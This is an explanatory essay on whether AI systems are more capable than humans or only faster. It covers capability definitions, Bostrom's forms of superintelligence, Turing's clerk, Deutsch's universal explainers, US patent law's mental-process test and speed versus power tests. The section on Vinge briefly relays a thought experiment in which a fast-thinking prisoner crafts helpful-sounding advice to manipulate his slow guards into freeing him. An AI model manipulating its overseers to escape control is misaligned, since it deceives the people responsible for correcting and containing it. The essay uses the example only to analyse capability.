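# Is the machine more capable or only faster? Tests of AI capability against what humans could do with enough time and tools

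## What does it mean to say that a machine is only faster?

Researchers, companies and regulators often describe the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing it with people. They call a system "human-level" if it does about as well as people on some range of tasks, and "superhuman" if it does better. A common reply is that the machine is only faster, because a person could do everything it does with enough time. Whether this is true depends largely on how many hours, which tools and how many colleagues the speaker allows the person. Almost every machine is only faster than a person with unlimited time, tools and help, but even a pocket calculator can do things that a person cannot do when these are tightly limited.

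### Capability under stated conditions

A capability is what a system can achieve on a kind of task under stated conditions of time, tools, attempts and instructions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a shorter definition from the philosophical literature: a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The quotation marks signal that the program need not have intentions. The paper also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks a capability, since the instructions may have been unclear or another attempt might have succeeded.

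Test scores measure performance rather than capability. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) treats a capability as a hidden factor that explains why scores differ and that evaluators have to infer from results on many kinds of task. If an examiner replaces easy questions with hard ones, the score drops, but a sound estimate of the capability should stay the same.

"Would reliably succeed if it tried" does not specify how long the trying may last. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines knowing how to solve a task as being able to produce a solution within a given amount of work and from a given amount of information. In chess, for example, a novice may need long calculation to understand a position that an expert understands almost at once. Without a limit on work, both understand the position, and the definition no longer distinguishes the expert from the novice. Sunehag adds that one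 chess engine may play better with little computation while another gains more from a large amount. Their ranking can then reverse as computation increases, so which engine is more capable depends on how much computation they are given.

Two other things have to stay fixed. Both sides must start with the same information, because a hint supplies part of the solution. The definition of the system must also stay the same, whether it is the language model alone or the model plus a program that prompts it, checks its answers and has it try again. The same choice arises for people, since a bookkeeper with a spreadsheet and one without are different systems for the purposes of comparison.

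A *human baseline* is the measured performance of specified people on the same task, used as a reference point for the machine. *Human equivalence* is the claim that a system matches specified people on specified tasks under specified conditions. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask "Compared to which humans?" in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI). For AGI they choose the median person across most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first system to reach that level to be superhuman at many of those tasks already. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, shows how odd a literal human standard would be by imagining a company that unveils a human-level AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913, and defends it by saying that most people can't either. This defence assumes that people work without pencil and paper, a condition Yampolskiy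 leaves unstated. With pencil and paper, a good many people can find the answer, 289,421.

### Sooner, more at once, or out of reach

A machine can outperform a person by doing the same thing faster, doing more of it at once, or doing something the person cannot do. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates this with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A translation program that finishes a page in a second is faster than a human translator, and a thousand copies can handle more pages at once. One of Yampolskiy's examples is a program that predicts a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina, a task that people do not do at all without computers.

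Bostrom gave these differences their best-known names in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about intellects far ahead of people in nearly every field. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

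When a task is hard to divide, speeding up one person helps more than adding people. *Superintelligence 5* observes that someone who looks up a fact on the internet at ten times normal speed needs a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side are only a little quicker than one. Groups also spend effort on communication. They bring more varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast thinker could try varied approaches in turn. The collective form is also awkward because Bostrom measures it against whatever cognitive systems already exist, which would seem to include companies and academic fields, whereas he measures speed against a human intellect. A participant in the reading group doubted that a threshold that moves in this way, and differs between kinds of entity, is much use in an argument.

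To say that a machine is only faster is to deny that its thinking is better in quality than a human's. Bostrom explains differences in quality by analogy with the gap between people and other animals, and between people who have some particular cognitive ability and people who lack it. His definition of qualitative superintelligence requires a machine to think at least as fast as a human. *Building Safer AGI* points out that a machine on deliberately restricted hardware might therefore think at human speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent. Bostrom had already written, in his answer to the website Edge's 2009 annual question, that faster processing was the obvious advantage, but that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter more.

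The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge made a similar distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), two decades before Bostrom's book. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and thought it could be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than he does. Given years of his own time, the prisoner could surely devise helpful-sounding advice that would lead them to free him. "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speeding up a human-equivalent mind. Vinge asked of a dog's mind running at very high speed, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any ..."

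Vinge's question is a thought experiment with no data behind it, and he leaves it unanswered. Most readers will still answer no, and would say that the structure of a dog's mind lacks something that extra time does not supply. Vinge remarks that the answer might be different if someone rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. The example shows that speed need not produce new abilities, but it cannot settle whether people stand to some possible machine as the dog stands to people. One may argue that the comparison fails because a person, unlike a dog, can carry out any computation step by step with enough paper and patience.

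Bostrom also distinguishes what a system can do as it stands, its *direct reach*, from what it could do after building something better, its *indirect reach*. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach because they suit different tasks, but their indirect reach is the same because each could in time produce the others.

People also have indirect reach, since they can build things that do what they can't do themselves. Genewein and colleagues note that humans could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first inventing a superintelligence and then giving it the task. If that counts as human ability, no machine achievement is beyond people, and "only faster" is true whatever the machine does. They reject this move as contrary to the spirit of the comparison and rule it out by fixing the number of people, the time and the technology. They say a superintelligence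 should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. These numbers are arbitrary, but the comparison needs some limits of this kind. The claim that a machine is only faster has content when it concerns direct reach and states the limits on the human side.

### Three meanings of "could a human do it?"

Even after direct reach is settled, the question "could a human do it?" has three meanings. The first is whether people could do the task in principle, however long it takes. The second is whether they could do it on the same budget as the machine. The third is whether they would probably have done it if the machine had not existed.

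Suppose a large company has a million supplier invoices and suspects fraud. A careful clerk needs five minutes to check one invoice. A machine checks them all in eight hours for 2,000 dollars.

In principle, people can process a million invoices. At five minutes each, the work would take about 83,000 hours, or some 42 working years, which is roughly one clerk's career. 500 clerks could finish in about a month.

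Clerks given the same budget as the machine cannot check all the invoices, whether the budget is measured in time or money. In the machine's eight hours, one clerk checks 96 invoices. The machine's 2,000 dollars pays for 50 hours of a clerk's work at 40 dollars an hour, enough to check 600. Either way, more than 99.9 per cent of the invoices remain unchecked. But the money budget gives the clerk about six times as many hours as the time budget, and that difference could decide the answer on a task where humans came closer to the machine.

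Whether people would have found the fraud without the machine depends on the company. Most likely it would have checked a sample, or only the largest invoices, and missed a fraudster who kept the amounts small. But if the law required a check on every invoice, the company might have hired its 500 clerks, and the machine would have saved it money and a month of waiting without changing what was found. People may also miss a fraud that they could have found as quickly as the machine. A corner shop's 90 invoices would take one clerk less than a day, well within the machine's eight hours, but perhaps nobody would ever have checked them.

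| Question | A million invoices, ordinary company | A million invoices, full check required by law | Ninety invoices, corner shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible for people in principle? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possible for one clerk in eight hours? | No | No | Yes |
| Likely without the machine? | Probably not | Yes | Perhaps not |

Any estimate of how long a task would take a human depends on the method and tools it assumes. Suppose a fraud can be detected only by comparing invoices, for example because two supposedly separate suppliers share a bank account. A million invoices make about 500 billion pairs, so a clerk who checked one pair a second would need roughly 69,000 working years. A clerk who sorted the list by account number in a spreadsheet would bring the matching entries together in minutes. Assuming a poor method or poor tools can therefore make an ordinary program look superhuman.

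Claims about what a person can do "in principle" can still assume a time limit. Yampolskiy proposes to estimate how fast an average person processes the information relevant to certain tasks, and then to show that 120 years, a generous human lifetime, would not be enough to learn them. This is a sensible way to test what one person can do, but it would not persuade an opponent who allows unlimited time, because it treats being too slow to meet a deadline as being unable to do the task. One person could check the invoices well within Yampolskiy's limit. Ten million invoices would take about 420 working years and exceed it, although each invoice would be no harder to check.

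Much of the dispute over "only faster" comes from switching between these meanings. A speaker makes the usually easy case that people could do the task in principle, and the listener concludes that the machine has changed nothing. That conclusion needs evidence about what people would have done without the machine.

### Where the question arises

The question arises most visibly with claims of superhuman performance. According to Sunehag, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours and produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. If mathematicians can follow such a proof line by line, people could in principle have written it. That doesn't show that 10,000 mathematicians could have written it in 88 hours, which nobody has tested. We can only guess how many years the field would have needed without the machine.

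Whether a machine is more capable than people also depends on how much human ability is taken as the standard, and definitions of general intelligence differ on this. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for AGI at the median person. Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, a test that people fail. Genewein and colleagues treat speed as a separate requirement. They set the bar for superintelligence at the achievements of a whole research field, and add that the system should do the same tasks in perhaps a tenth of the time. They also considered a definition without a human time limit, under which a system is superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its results. They set it aside, partly because it might put the bar much higher.

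Capability is hard to measure in advance, so safety rules sometimes rely on the amount of computation, which is easy to count. According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose system poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This threshold measures scale, and the legislators expected to adjust it over time and supplement it with benchmarks of capability. A regulator worried about a particular harm, such as help with building a weapon, also needs to know what people could already do without the system, which even a good capability score doesn't measure. Researchers use the term *uplift* for the difference that access to the system makes to people's results.

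## Is there anything a human with unlimited time could not do?

With unlimited time and paper, a person could work through a machine's program by hand and get the same output. A test that doesn't limit time or paper can therefore never show that a machine is beyond human reach. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and holds that people could understand anything a machine understands, which is harder to establish. American patent examiners face a similar question, and they have had to limit what the imagined person can do.

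### The clerk with pencil and paper

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), the British mathematician Alan Turing worked out what a person can do when calculating a number by a fixed method. He pictured a clerk, then called a "computer", working on squared paper. The clerk has a limited stock of symbols, because in an unlimited stock some would look too alike to tell apart. He can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. His next step depends on the symbols he sees and on his "state of mind", and Turing assumed that the number of these states is also limited. In a single step the clerk changes at most one symbol or moves to a nearby square. Turing replaced each state of mind with a numbered setting inside a machine and concluded that the machine could calculate whatever the clerk could. He also showed that one machine, the universal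 machine, could imitate any other if its tape carried a description of that machine.

The American logician Alonzo Church had reached an equivalent definition of calculation in a different way. The claim that these definitions cover every fixed method of calculation is now called the Church–Turing thesis. Nobody can prove it, because "fixed method" is an informal idea, and Turing wrote that any argument for it must ultimately rest on intuition.

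Turing argued from the clerk to the machine. Someone who says that a machine is only faster has to argue from the machine to the clerk, which is easier, because a machine's steps are simpler than most things clerks do. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI system that runs on a digital computer consists of exact instructions and stored numbers, and there are finitely many of both.
2. Each instruction breaks down into steps that a clerk can take with pencil and paper.
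3. A clerk who has enough time and paper, and who corrects every mistake, can take any finite number of such steps.
4. The same steps on the same input lead to the same output, whoever takes them.

The clerk can therefore reproduce any output of any such system. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but the clerk can throw dice or use the same random numbers as the machine.

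For digital computers, this conclusion doesn't depend on the Church–Turing thesis, since engineers design them to work in simple steps that a clerk could follow. The thesis matters for machines that work in some other way. An ordinary program can simulate a quantum computer, so a clerk with unlimited time can too, though the known methods may need exponentially more steps. A device that calculated something no Turing machine can calculate would refute the argument, but nobody has built one. The argument also applies only when the answer can wait. A clerk could work out when a self-driving car should brake, but not in time to prevent a crash.

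A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. To write each token, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A model that uses 100 billion weights therefore needs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. A clerk who did one operation a second, day and night, would need about 6,300 years to write one token.

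| Work done by hand at one operation a second | Operations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| One word-piece | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 6,300 |
| A 100-word answer (about 130 word-pieces) | 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 820,000 |
| Training a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

At one operation a second, a clerk who finished computing the model's first word-piece today would have started about a thousand years before anyone invented writing. Training the model at that rate would take about 23 million times the age of the universe. Most people would be even slower, since they need more than a second to multiply two three-digit numbers.

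These figures do not refute the argument, because a person with unlimited time could spend 6,300 years on a task. But by the same reasoning, a person could do the work of any program that anyone will ever write.

Unlimited time does not make everything possible. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will go on producing digits forever. A person following fixed rules can't do this either, because a machine could follow the same rules. Since neither can solve this problem, it isn't an example of a machine doing something a person can't.

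### Deutsch's universal explainers

The clerk may have no idea what his output means, but Deutsch's claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) is about understanding. He holds that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that has an explanation. His argument, reproduced in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, is a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no automation could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and Deutsch thinks believing this is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". On his view, a thinking machine could differ from people only in speed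 and memory, both of which people can increase with tools.

Deutsch's claim is about AIs that are people, meaning general-purpose explainers, and he tentatively assumes that every real AI would be one. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview for the Dutch research organisation TNO, he called AGI almost the opposite of the familiar AI that plays chess or diagnoses diseases. Familiar AI has to do what its programmers tell it, and he accepts that it does this better than people. His claim therefore doesn't imply that people can match a chess program at chess.

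alanf, a forum participant who defends Deutsch, rejects the reading that Deutsch argues from Turing, inferring that people can understand anything because they can compute anything computable. Deutsch allows that there may be levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer, and alanf points out that he would hardly need them if computing and explaining were the same thing. alanf himself argues that if people learn to write an AGI, they will be able to simulate it, so speed and memory will not limit what they can understand, and any limit would have to come from something else.

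The weaker half of Deutsch's dilemma is the step from "people could never understand it" to "it has no explanation". An explanation might exist that some other mind could grasp and ours could not. Deutsch would presumably reply that the other mind's advantage must come down to speed or memory, but that is the point in dispute. History gives him some support, since human brains evolved long before science and people still discovered quantum theory. But we can't learn from history about explanations that nobody has found. One participant in the online discussion points out that no human could think of an example of something humans can't think of.

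Deutsch must also account for people who fail at much simpler tasks. An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him whether such people could explain quantum computing, and whether his theory fails if they could not. Deutsch accepted that some people with brain damage would need better hardware. But if 24 per cent of the population fail at a task such as reading a driving licence, he said, the cause must be software, by which he means ideas that they could in principle acquire. He may be right, but if every failure counts as a missing idea, no observed failure can count against universality. The claim is then as little use as the clerk's argument for comparing a person with a machine.

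### Carrying out steps and understanding the result

The Ackermann function is a short rule that produces enormous numbers from small ones. Its value for 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits. A participant in the discussion of Deutsch writes that he could probably compute its value for 5 and 5 with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but that he would not understand the result in the sense of being able to tell himself a story about it. Mathematicians, however, understand a good deal about how fast the function grows without having computed its value for 5 and 5.

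Another participant says that in kindergarten he could have learned to perform every operation of Boolean logic by moving symbols around, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it. If he had forgotten a rule, he could not have worked it out again. The philosopher John Searle makes a similar point with his Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. The participant grants Deutsch that a person whose brain received gradual additions might come to understand anything. But that person might not be able to explain it to their present self, so people as they are now might still be unable to follow.

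Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that his pencil and he were cleverer than he was alone. The participant replies that the important points on Einstein's paper went back into his head, where he could reason with them. That is a useful way to tell a tool from a substitute. A clerk working through a language model's calculations has nothing comparable to take back into his head. If he printed the model's 100 billion weights at 500 to a page, they would fill 200 million pages, and he could learn nothing about the answer from any single page.

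Turing's clerk has a limited span of attention, but this hardly matters for calculation, because he can look at the squares one after another. Turing noted that people can't tell two very long rows of nines apart at a glance and have to compare them figure by figure. Limited attention may matter more for understanding. To notice that a fact on page 3 bears on a fact on page 150 million, a person has to live long enough to read both and then have them in mind at the same time.

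The blog post *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects more generally that Deutsch confuses what an idealised mind could do with how actual minds perform. All ordinary computers are universal in Turing's sense if we ignore their limited memory, but nobody concludes that they are equally capable.

The clerk's defenders can offer a remedy for each practical limit. Paper makes up for a short memory. For a short life, they can borrow from Turing, who imagined a clerk who does one step at a sitting and then leaves a note explaining how to go on. A successor could continue from the note. Even so, at 2,000 working hours a year, one word-piece takes nearly 28,000 working years, or about 700 careers of 40 years each.

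A human can also reduce errors by repeating each step. Suppose a clerk gets one step in a hundred wrong and his mistakes are independent. If he does every step 17 times and accepts the majority result, the chance of even one wrong step in computing the whole word-piece falls below one per cent, but the time rises from 6,300 years to about 108,000. Taking the majority helps much less if he tends to repeat the same mistake.

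After these repairs, the work is being done by an institution that has lasted longer than any civilisation and whose members don't know what it is for. That is a strange meaning for "a human could do it". More time would let a person finish a long sum, but not turn that person into such an institution. So for most practical purposes, limits of memory, lifespan and accuracy determine what people can do, even though each is only a matter of degree in theory.

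### Four limits that make the test informative

Suppose a machine plans a short delivery route through 200 towns, and we want to know whether a human planner could have done as well. We need to set four limits before we can learn anything from the planner's success or failure.

The human with unlimited time has to find the method herself. If she gets a printout of the machine's program, she can follow it to the same answer, and we learn only that she can follow instructions. If the machine learned its method from data, withholding the finished program is not enough, because she could use the training procedure to train the same program on paper. She should get the task and the information the machine had about it, but not the finished program or the training procedure.

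The human in such a test also needs a deadline. There are about 2 × 10<sup>372</sup> different round trips through 200 towns, and someone with unlimited time could list them all, measure each one and pick the shortest. That takes patience but no skill at planning. With a deadline, the human has to decide which routes are worth considering, and knowing how to do this is a large part of being a good planner.

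She must use the same tools throughout, because letting her build new ones would bring back her indirect reach. A map, a calculator and a ruler would be a reasonable set. With route-planning software she might match the machine in minutes, but the result would depend mostly on the software.

Finally, she should be able to explain the result, because she might have found the route by luck or by a rule she learned by rote. We can ask her why the route avoids the mountain pass, or how it should change if a bridge closes. If she can answer without starting over, she understands what she has done.

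This last requirement, explanation, is the most open to dispute, because a planner with thirty years' experience may draw an excellent route without being able to say why it is good. Explanation is needed to show that people could understand what the machine found, but repeated success on new maps is better evidence that they could get equally good results.

With these limits, the test can come out either way. If the planner matches the machine by the deadline, the machine did nothing on this task that she couldn't do. If she fails, it outperformed her under these conditions, and we can see whether she would have matched it with another week or a better tool.

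### The mental-process test in US patent law

US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and courts count mental processes, which are procedures a person can carry out by thinking, as abstract ideas. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any program, so without limits this rule would bar all software patents. Judges and officials have spent half a century deciding what those limits should be.

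In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) the Supreme Court considered a method for converting numbers from binary-coded decimal to ordinary binary. Binary-coded decimal gives each digit its own four-figure code, so 53 becomes 0101 0011, while in ordinary binary 53 is 110101. A person with a short table could make the conversion mentally. Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the Court that a digital computer solves a problem by "doing arithmetic as a person would do it by head and hand". He also objected that the formula had no substantial practical use except on digital computers, so a patent on this use would in effect be a patent on the algorithm itself. *Gottschalk v. Benson ruling by US Supreme Court on 20 November 1972*, a page on ESP Wiki, which campaigns against software patents, quotes the Court as excluding mental processes because they are among "the basic tools of scientific and technological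 work".

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, addressed a question close to "only faster" in *SiRF Technology v. International Trade Commission* (2010). The patents covered ways of calculating a GPS receiver's position from its estimated distances to several satellites. The court held that a machine helps a patent only if it plays a significant part in making the method possible, not if it merely lets people reach a solution "more quickly". The judges found no evidence that anyone could do these calculations entirely in the mind, and added that without a receiver there would be no distances to calculate with. The need for a receiver is the stronger reason, because a person given the distances could do the algebra slowly but could never pick up a satellite's radio signal, even with unlimited time.

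A year later, in *CyberSource v. Retail Decisions* (2011), the same court, the Federal Circuit, struck down claims to a method of detecting credit card fraud on the internet. According to the law firm Skadden's *Federal Circuit Ruling Is Another Step in the Evolving Standard for Patentability* (2011), the judges reasoned that a person could read the transaction records, list those from a particular internet address and spot a likely fraud by looking. The steps could happen in the mind or "by a human using a pen and paper". The claim would have covered a check on ten transactions as well as on ten million, so it was easy to imagine someone doing it by hand. SLW, another law firm, notes that the court gave weight to the absence of any particular fraud-detection algorithm in the claim. The judges left room for calculations that need a computer "as a practical matter", a phrase quoted in ESP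 Wiki's *US CAFC Cybersource v. Retail 16 Aug 2011*, and gave *SiRF* as an example.

In *McRO v. Bandai Namco* (2016), the Federal Circuit held that claims to software were eligible for a patent even though people already did the same job. The software moved the lips and faces of animated characters in time with recorded speech, which animators had done by eye. An animator with enough time could produce a similar scene, but the court looked at how the software produced it, using specific rules that differed from the animators' way of working.

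The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has to turn such decisions into instructions for its examiners. Its *2019 Revised Patent Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance* made mental processes one of three groups of abstract ideas, alongside mathematical concepts and certain methods of organising human activity. In *Reminders on evaluating subject matter eligibility of claims under 35 U.S.C. 101*, a memorandum of 4 August 2025, Deputy Commissioner for Patents Charles Kim reminded examiners who handle software and AI of the existing test. Under that test, a claim recites a mental process when it contains steps that "can practically be performed in the human mind", such as observations, evaluations, judgments and opinions. Examiners must not stretch the group to cover steps that the mind is not equipped to perform, including those involving AI.

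The word "practically" excludes most of what the clerk with unlimited time could do. Mondaq's *AI Patent Eligibility 2025* describes two of the Office's examples from July 2024. In the first, software turns a cluster of numbers into the waveform of a voice, which the Office says a mind cannot practically do. A clerk could calculate the waveform point by point, but the Office does not count work that takes so long. In the second, software sorts vectors, which are lists of numbers, into clusters. The Office treats this as a mental process because a person could do the sorting in their head, presumably with only a few vectors. The outcome can therefore depend on how small a case an examiner can imagine under the claim's wording.

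A claim that uses a computer can still belong to the mental-process group. BlueIron IP's *§2106.04(a)(2) Abstract Idea Groupings*, an annotated copy of part of the examiners' manual, lists claims that merely put a mental process on an ordinary computer. One was for a voting system, and the Federal Circuit said its steps were "human cognitive actions" that people had performed for hundreds of years. Such a claim can still be eligible if, taken as a whole, it improves a computer or another technology. On this point, Kim cites *McRO*, which distinguishes claiming a particular way to achieve an outcome from claiming only the idea of it. Kim adds that in a close case, examiners should reject a claim only if it is more likely than not ineligible.

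Later changes concern other parts of the analysis. In December 2025 the USPTO (2025) announced a revision of the manual on what counts as an improvement to technology. *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance* (Rogitz, 2026) reports new advice from April 2026 on the declarations applicants can file to support eligibility. The Office cannot change the law, as Mondaq's *AI Patent Outlook For 2026* points out, so the courts may still reject a patent that an examiner has allowed. The Supreme Court has not stepped in, and *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 it declined to hear two more cases about computer-related inventions.

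Patent law sets only some of the limits that a test of ability needs. It allows the person a pen and paper, and the word "practically" restricts the time without giving a number of hours. But the patent claim also gives the person the steps of the method, and the person doesn't have to explain the result. This suits the rule's purpose, which is to decide whether a process is the kind of thing that anyone may patent, not to measure intelligence. The rule would exclude a brilliant shortcut in mental arithmetic, while one of Kim's examples of something it does not exclude is a scheme for encoding serial numbers on radio tags.

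## Why is processing speed a weak sign of ability, and when does it matter?

Speed is weak evidence of ability because a machine that takes the same steps as a person, only faster, needs no skill that the person lacks. Extra speed also helps little with problems where each added choice multiplies the possibilities. Computers that were by some estimates as fast as a human brain ran for years without showing any general ability. Speed matters much more when an answer is useless after a deadline, or when people could always have done a task but nobody could afford it.

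### What a machine a million times faster can do

Suppose a town council has 100 proposals for projects such as playgrounds and bus shelters. Each has a cost in whole thousands of dollars and a score for its benefit. The council wants the set with the greatest total benefit that fits a budget of one million dollars. The obvious method is to check every possible set. Each proposal is either in or out, so every additional proposal doubles the number of sets.

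An official who checks one set of proposals a second needs about five hours to check every possible set drawn from 14 proposals. In the same time, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more proposals, because each added proposal doubles the number of sets, and 20 doublings multiply it by 1,048,576.

| Sets checked per second | Proposals manageable in about five hours |
|---|---|
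| 1 | 14 |
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 34 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 54 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 74 |

All 100 proposals can be combined into about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> sets. The machine that checks a million sets a second would need 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> years to check them all, roughly three million times the age of the universe.

A better method helps far more than speed. The official can take the proposals one at a time and keep a list of 1,000 amounts, from $1,000 to $1 million. Beside each amount, she writes the greatest benefit it can buy from the proposals considered so far. When she reaches a new proposal, she goes through the amounts and compares leaving the proposal out with funding it and spending the rest in the best way already on her list. That makes 100,000 comparisons. At one a second, she finishes in 28 hours and can trace back which proposals to fund. She has solved a problem that a machine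 a million times faster could not solve with a worse method. If the machine used her method, it would finish in a tenth of a second, and speed would be its only advantage.

This argument depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the task. A machine that becomes a million times faster can check a million times as many invoices one by one, but only a thousand times as many if it has to compare every pair. Programs that search selectively, as chess engines do, also gain more from extra speed than programs that try every possibility.

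In some tasks, more speed soon stops improving performance. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, an article on whether machine intelligence could grow without limit, gives the example of noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy to learn and more speed cannot improve on it. Perfect play also exists in Go, but Hutter doubts that the universe contains enough matter to build a machine that could find it by searching every possible game to the end.

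### Computers as fast as a brain

If thinking is a kind of computation, one might expect a machine to think roughly as well as a person once it performs as many operations per second as a human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that number in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He compared the work of the retina, which detects edges and movement, with that of computer vision programs, and concluded that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain.

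Hutter cites estimates of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> floating-point operations per second for the human brain. Researchers made these estimates by counting neurons and their connections, by scaling up simulations of small parts of the brain, and by comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that processes sound. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a review written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He saw a less than 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

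| Estimate for the human brain | Operations per second | First supercomputer above it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10<sup>14</sup> | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10<sup>15</sup> | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| Top of the range Hutter cites | 10<sup>16</sup> | K computer, 2011 |

Moravec counted instructions, while supercomputer rankings count floating-point operations, so the first row is only a rough match. Scientists used these machines mostly to simulate physical systems such as nuclear weapons and the climate. None of the machines could hold a conversation or learn an unfamiliar job.

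One reply is that the estimates may be too low. In 2022, Frontier became the first supercomputer to pass 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second on the standard ranking, but it was still about a thousand times short of Carlsmith's upper figure. In 2013, researchers used the K computer to simulate a network of 1.73 billion neurons, about 2 per cent of the number in a human brain, and needed 40 minutes of computing for one second of activity. If the computing needed grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a whole brain at its natural speed would take about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. But Moravec and Carlsmith were estimating the computing needed to do the brain's tasks, and a program may be able to do those without imitating the brain's cells.

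A better reply is that nobody had written a program that could have given these supercomputers general ability. Their example shows that speed isn't enough without suitable software, but the recent history of AI suggests that speed matters once the software exists. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, attributes recent breakthroughs to exponential growth in the computation that researchers apply to a problem. Fast hardware may well be necessary for a capable machine, but we can infer little from it about what the machine can do.

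### Speeding up the thinker or the world

The examples of the council's official and the supercomputers suggest that speed and intelligence are quite separate. Hutter shows that they are harder to separate when a thinker has to act in a changing world. He considers an agent (anything that observes and acts) and its environment.

If a doctor in an emergency department thought and moved twice as fast, and the illnesses, nurses and laboratory also ran twice as fast, everything would happen in the same order and she would make the same decisions. Nobody inside the hospital could notice the change without a clock outside it.

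Now suppose that only the doctor speeds up, and she thinks twice as fast. If a patient needs a decision within ten minutes, the doctor can do twenty minutes' worth of thinking in that time. She may consider a rarer diagnosis or catch a mistake in the dose, so her decisions should improve. But laboratory tests still take as long as before, and Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what extra thought can extract from the same information.

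If only the environment speeds up, test results arrive sooner, so the doctor can base each decision on more of them but has less time to think about what they mean. Hutter compares the environment to slow colleagues. If they start answering faster, a person gets more done without thinking any faster.

The same increase in an agent's speed can therefore improve its decisions or leave them unchanged, depending on what happens around it. Hutter also asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same output for the same input. Calling it more intelligent seems odd when the programs are doing sums with no deadline. In the emergency department, though, the slower program might not answer before the patient died, and the two would no longer behave the same.

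An agent also has to make use of the extra time. A thermostat that runs a million times faster still switches the heating on at the same temperature. Other programs, called anytime algorithms, give better answers the longer they run, but Hutter notes that many of them level off below the best possible answer on complicated problems, especially those that involve learning. He concludes that drawing a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is "non-trivial".

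Hutter's article also suggests a way to test whether a machine is only faster. He imagines people watching a society of very fast minds inside a computer. If those minds differed from ours mainly in speed, we could record what they did and understand it in slow motion. Hutter thinks this is unlikely, because people would already have to be near the upper limit of intelligence. We could test a single achievement the same way, by slowing the machine's work to a human pace and seeing whether people can follow it. Success would be weak evidence that they could have produced the work themselves, since following a proof is easier than finding one. If they couldn't follow it at any pace, speed would not explain the difference.

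### Speed tests and power tests

In *Theory of Mental Tests* (1950), the psychologist Harold Gulliksen distinguished pure speed tests from pure power tests. A speed test has items so easy that everyone would get them right with enough time, such as crossing out every letter "e" on a page, so the score depends on how many items a person finishes. A power test has hard items and enough time to attempt them all, so the score depends on which ones a person can solve. Most real tests mix the two.

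A pocket calculator would beat anyone on a speed test in arithmetic but score zero on a power test that asked for proofs, however much time it had. If a machine is only faster than people, it should win speed tests but do no better than people on power tests.

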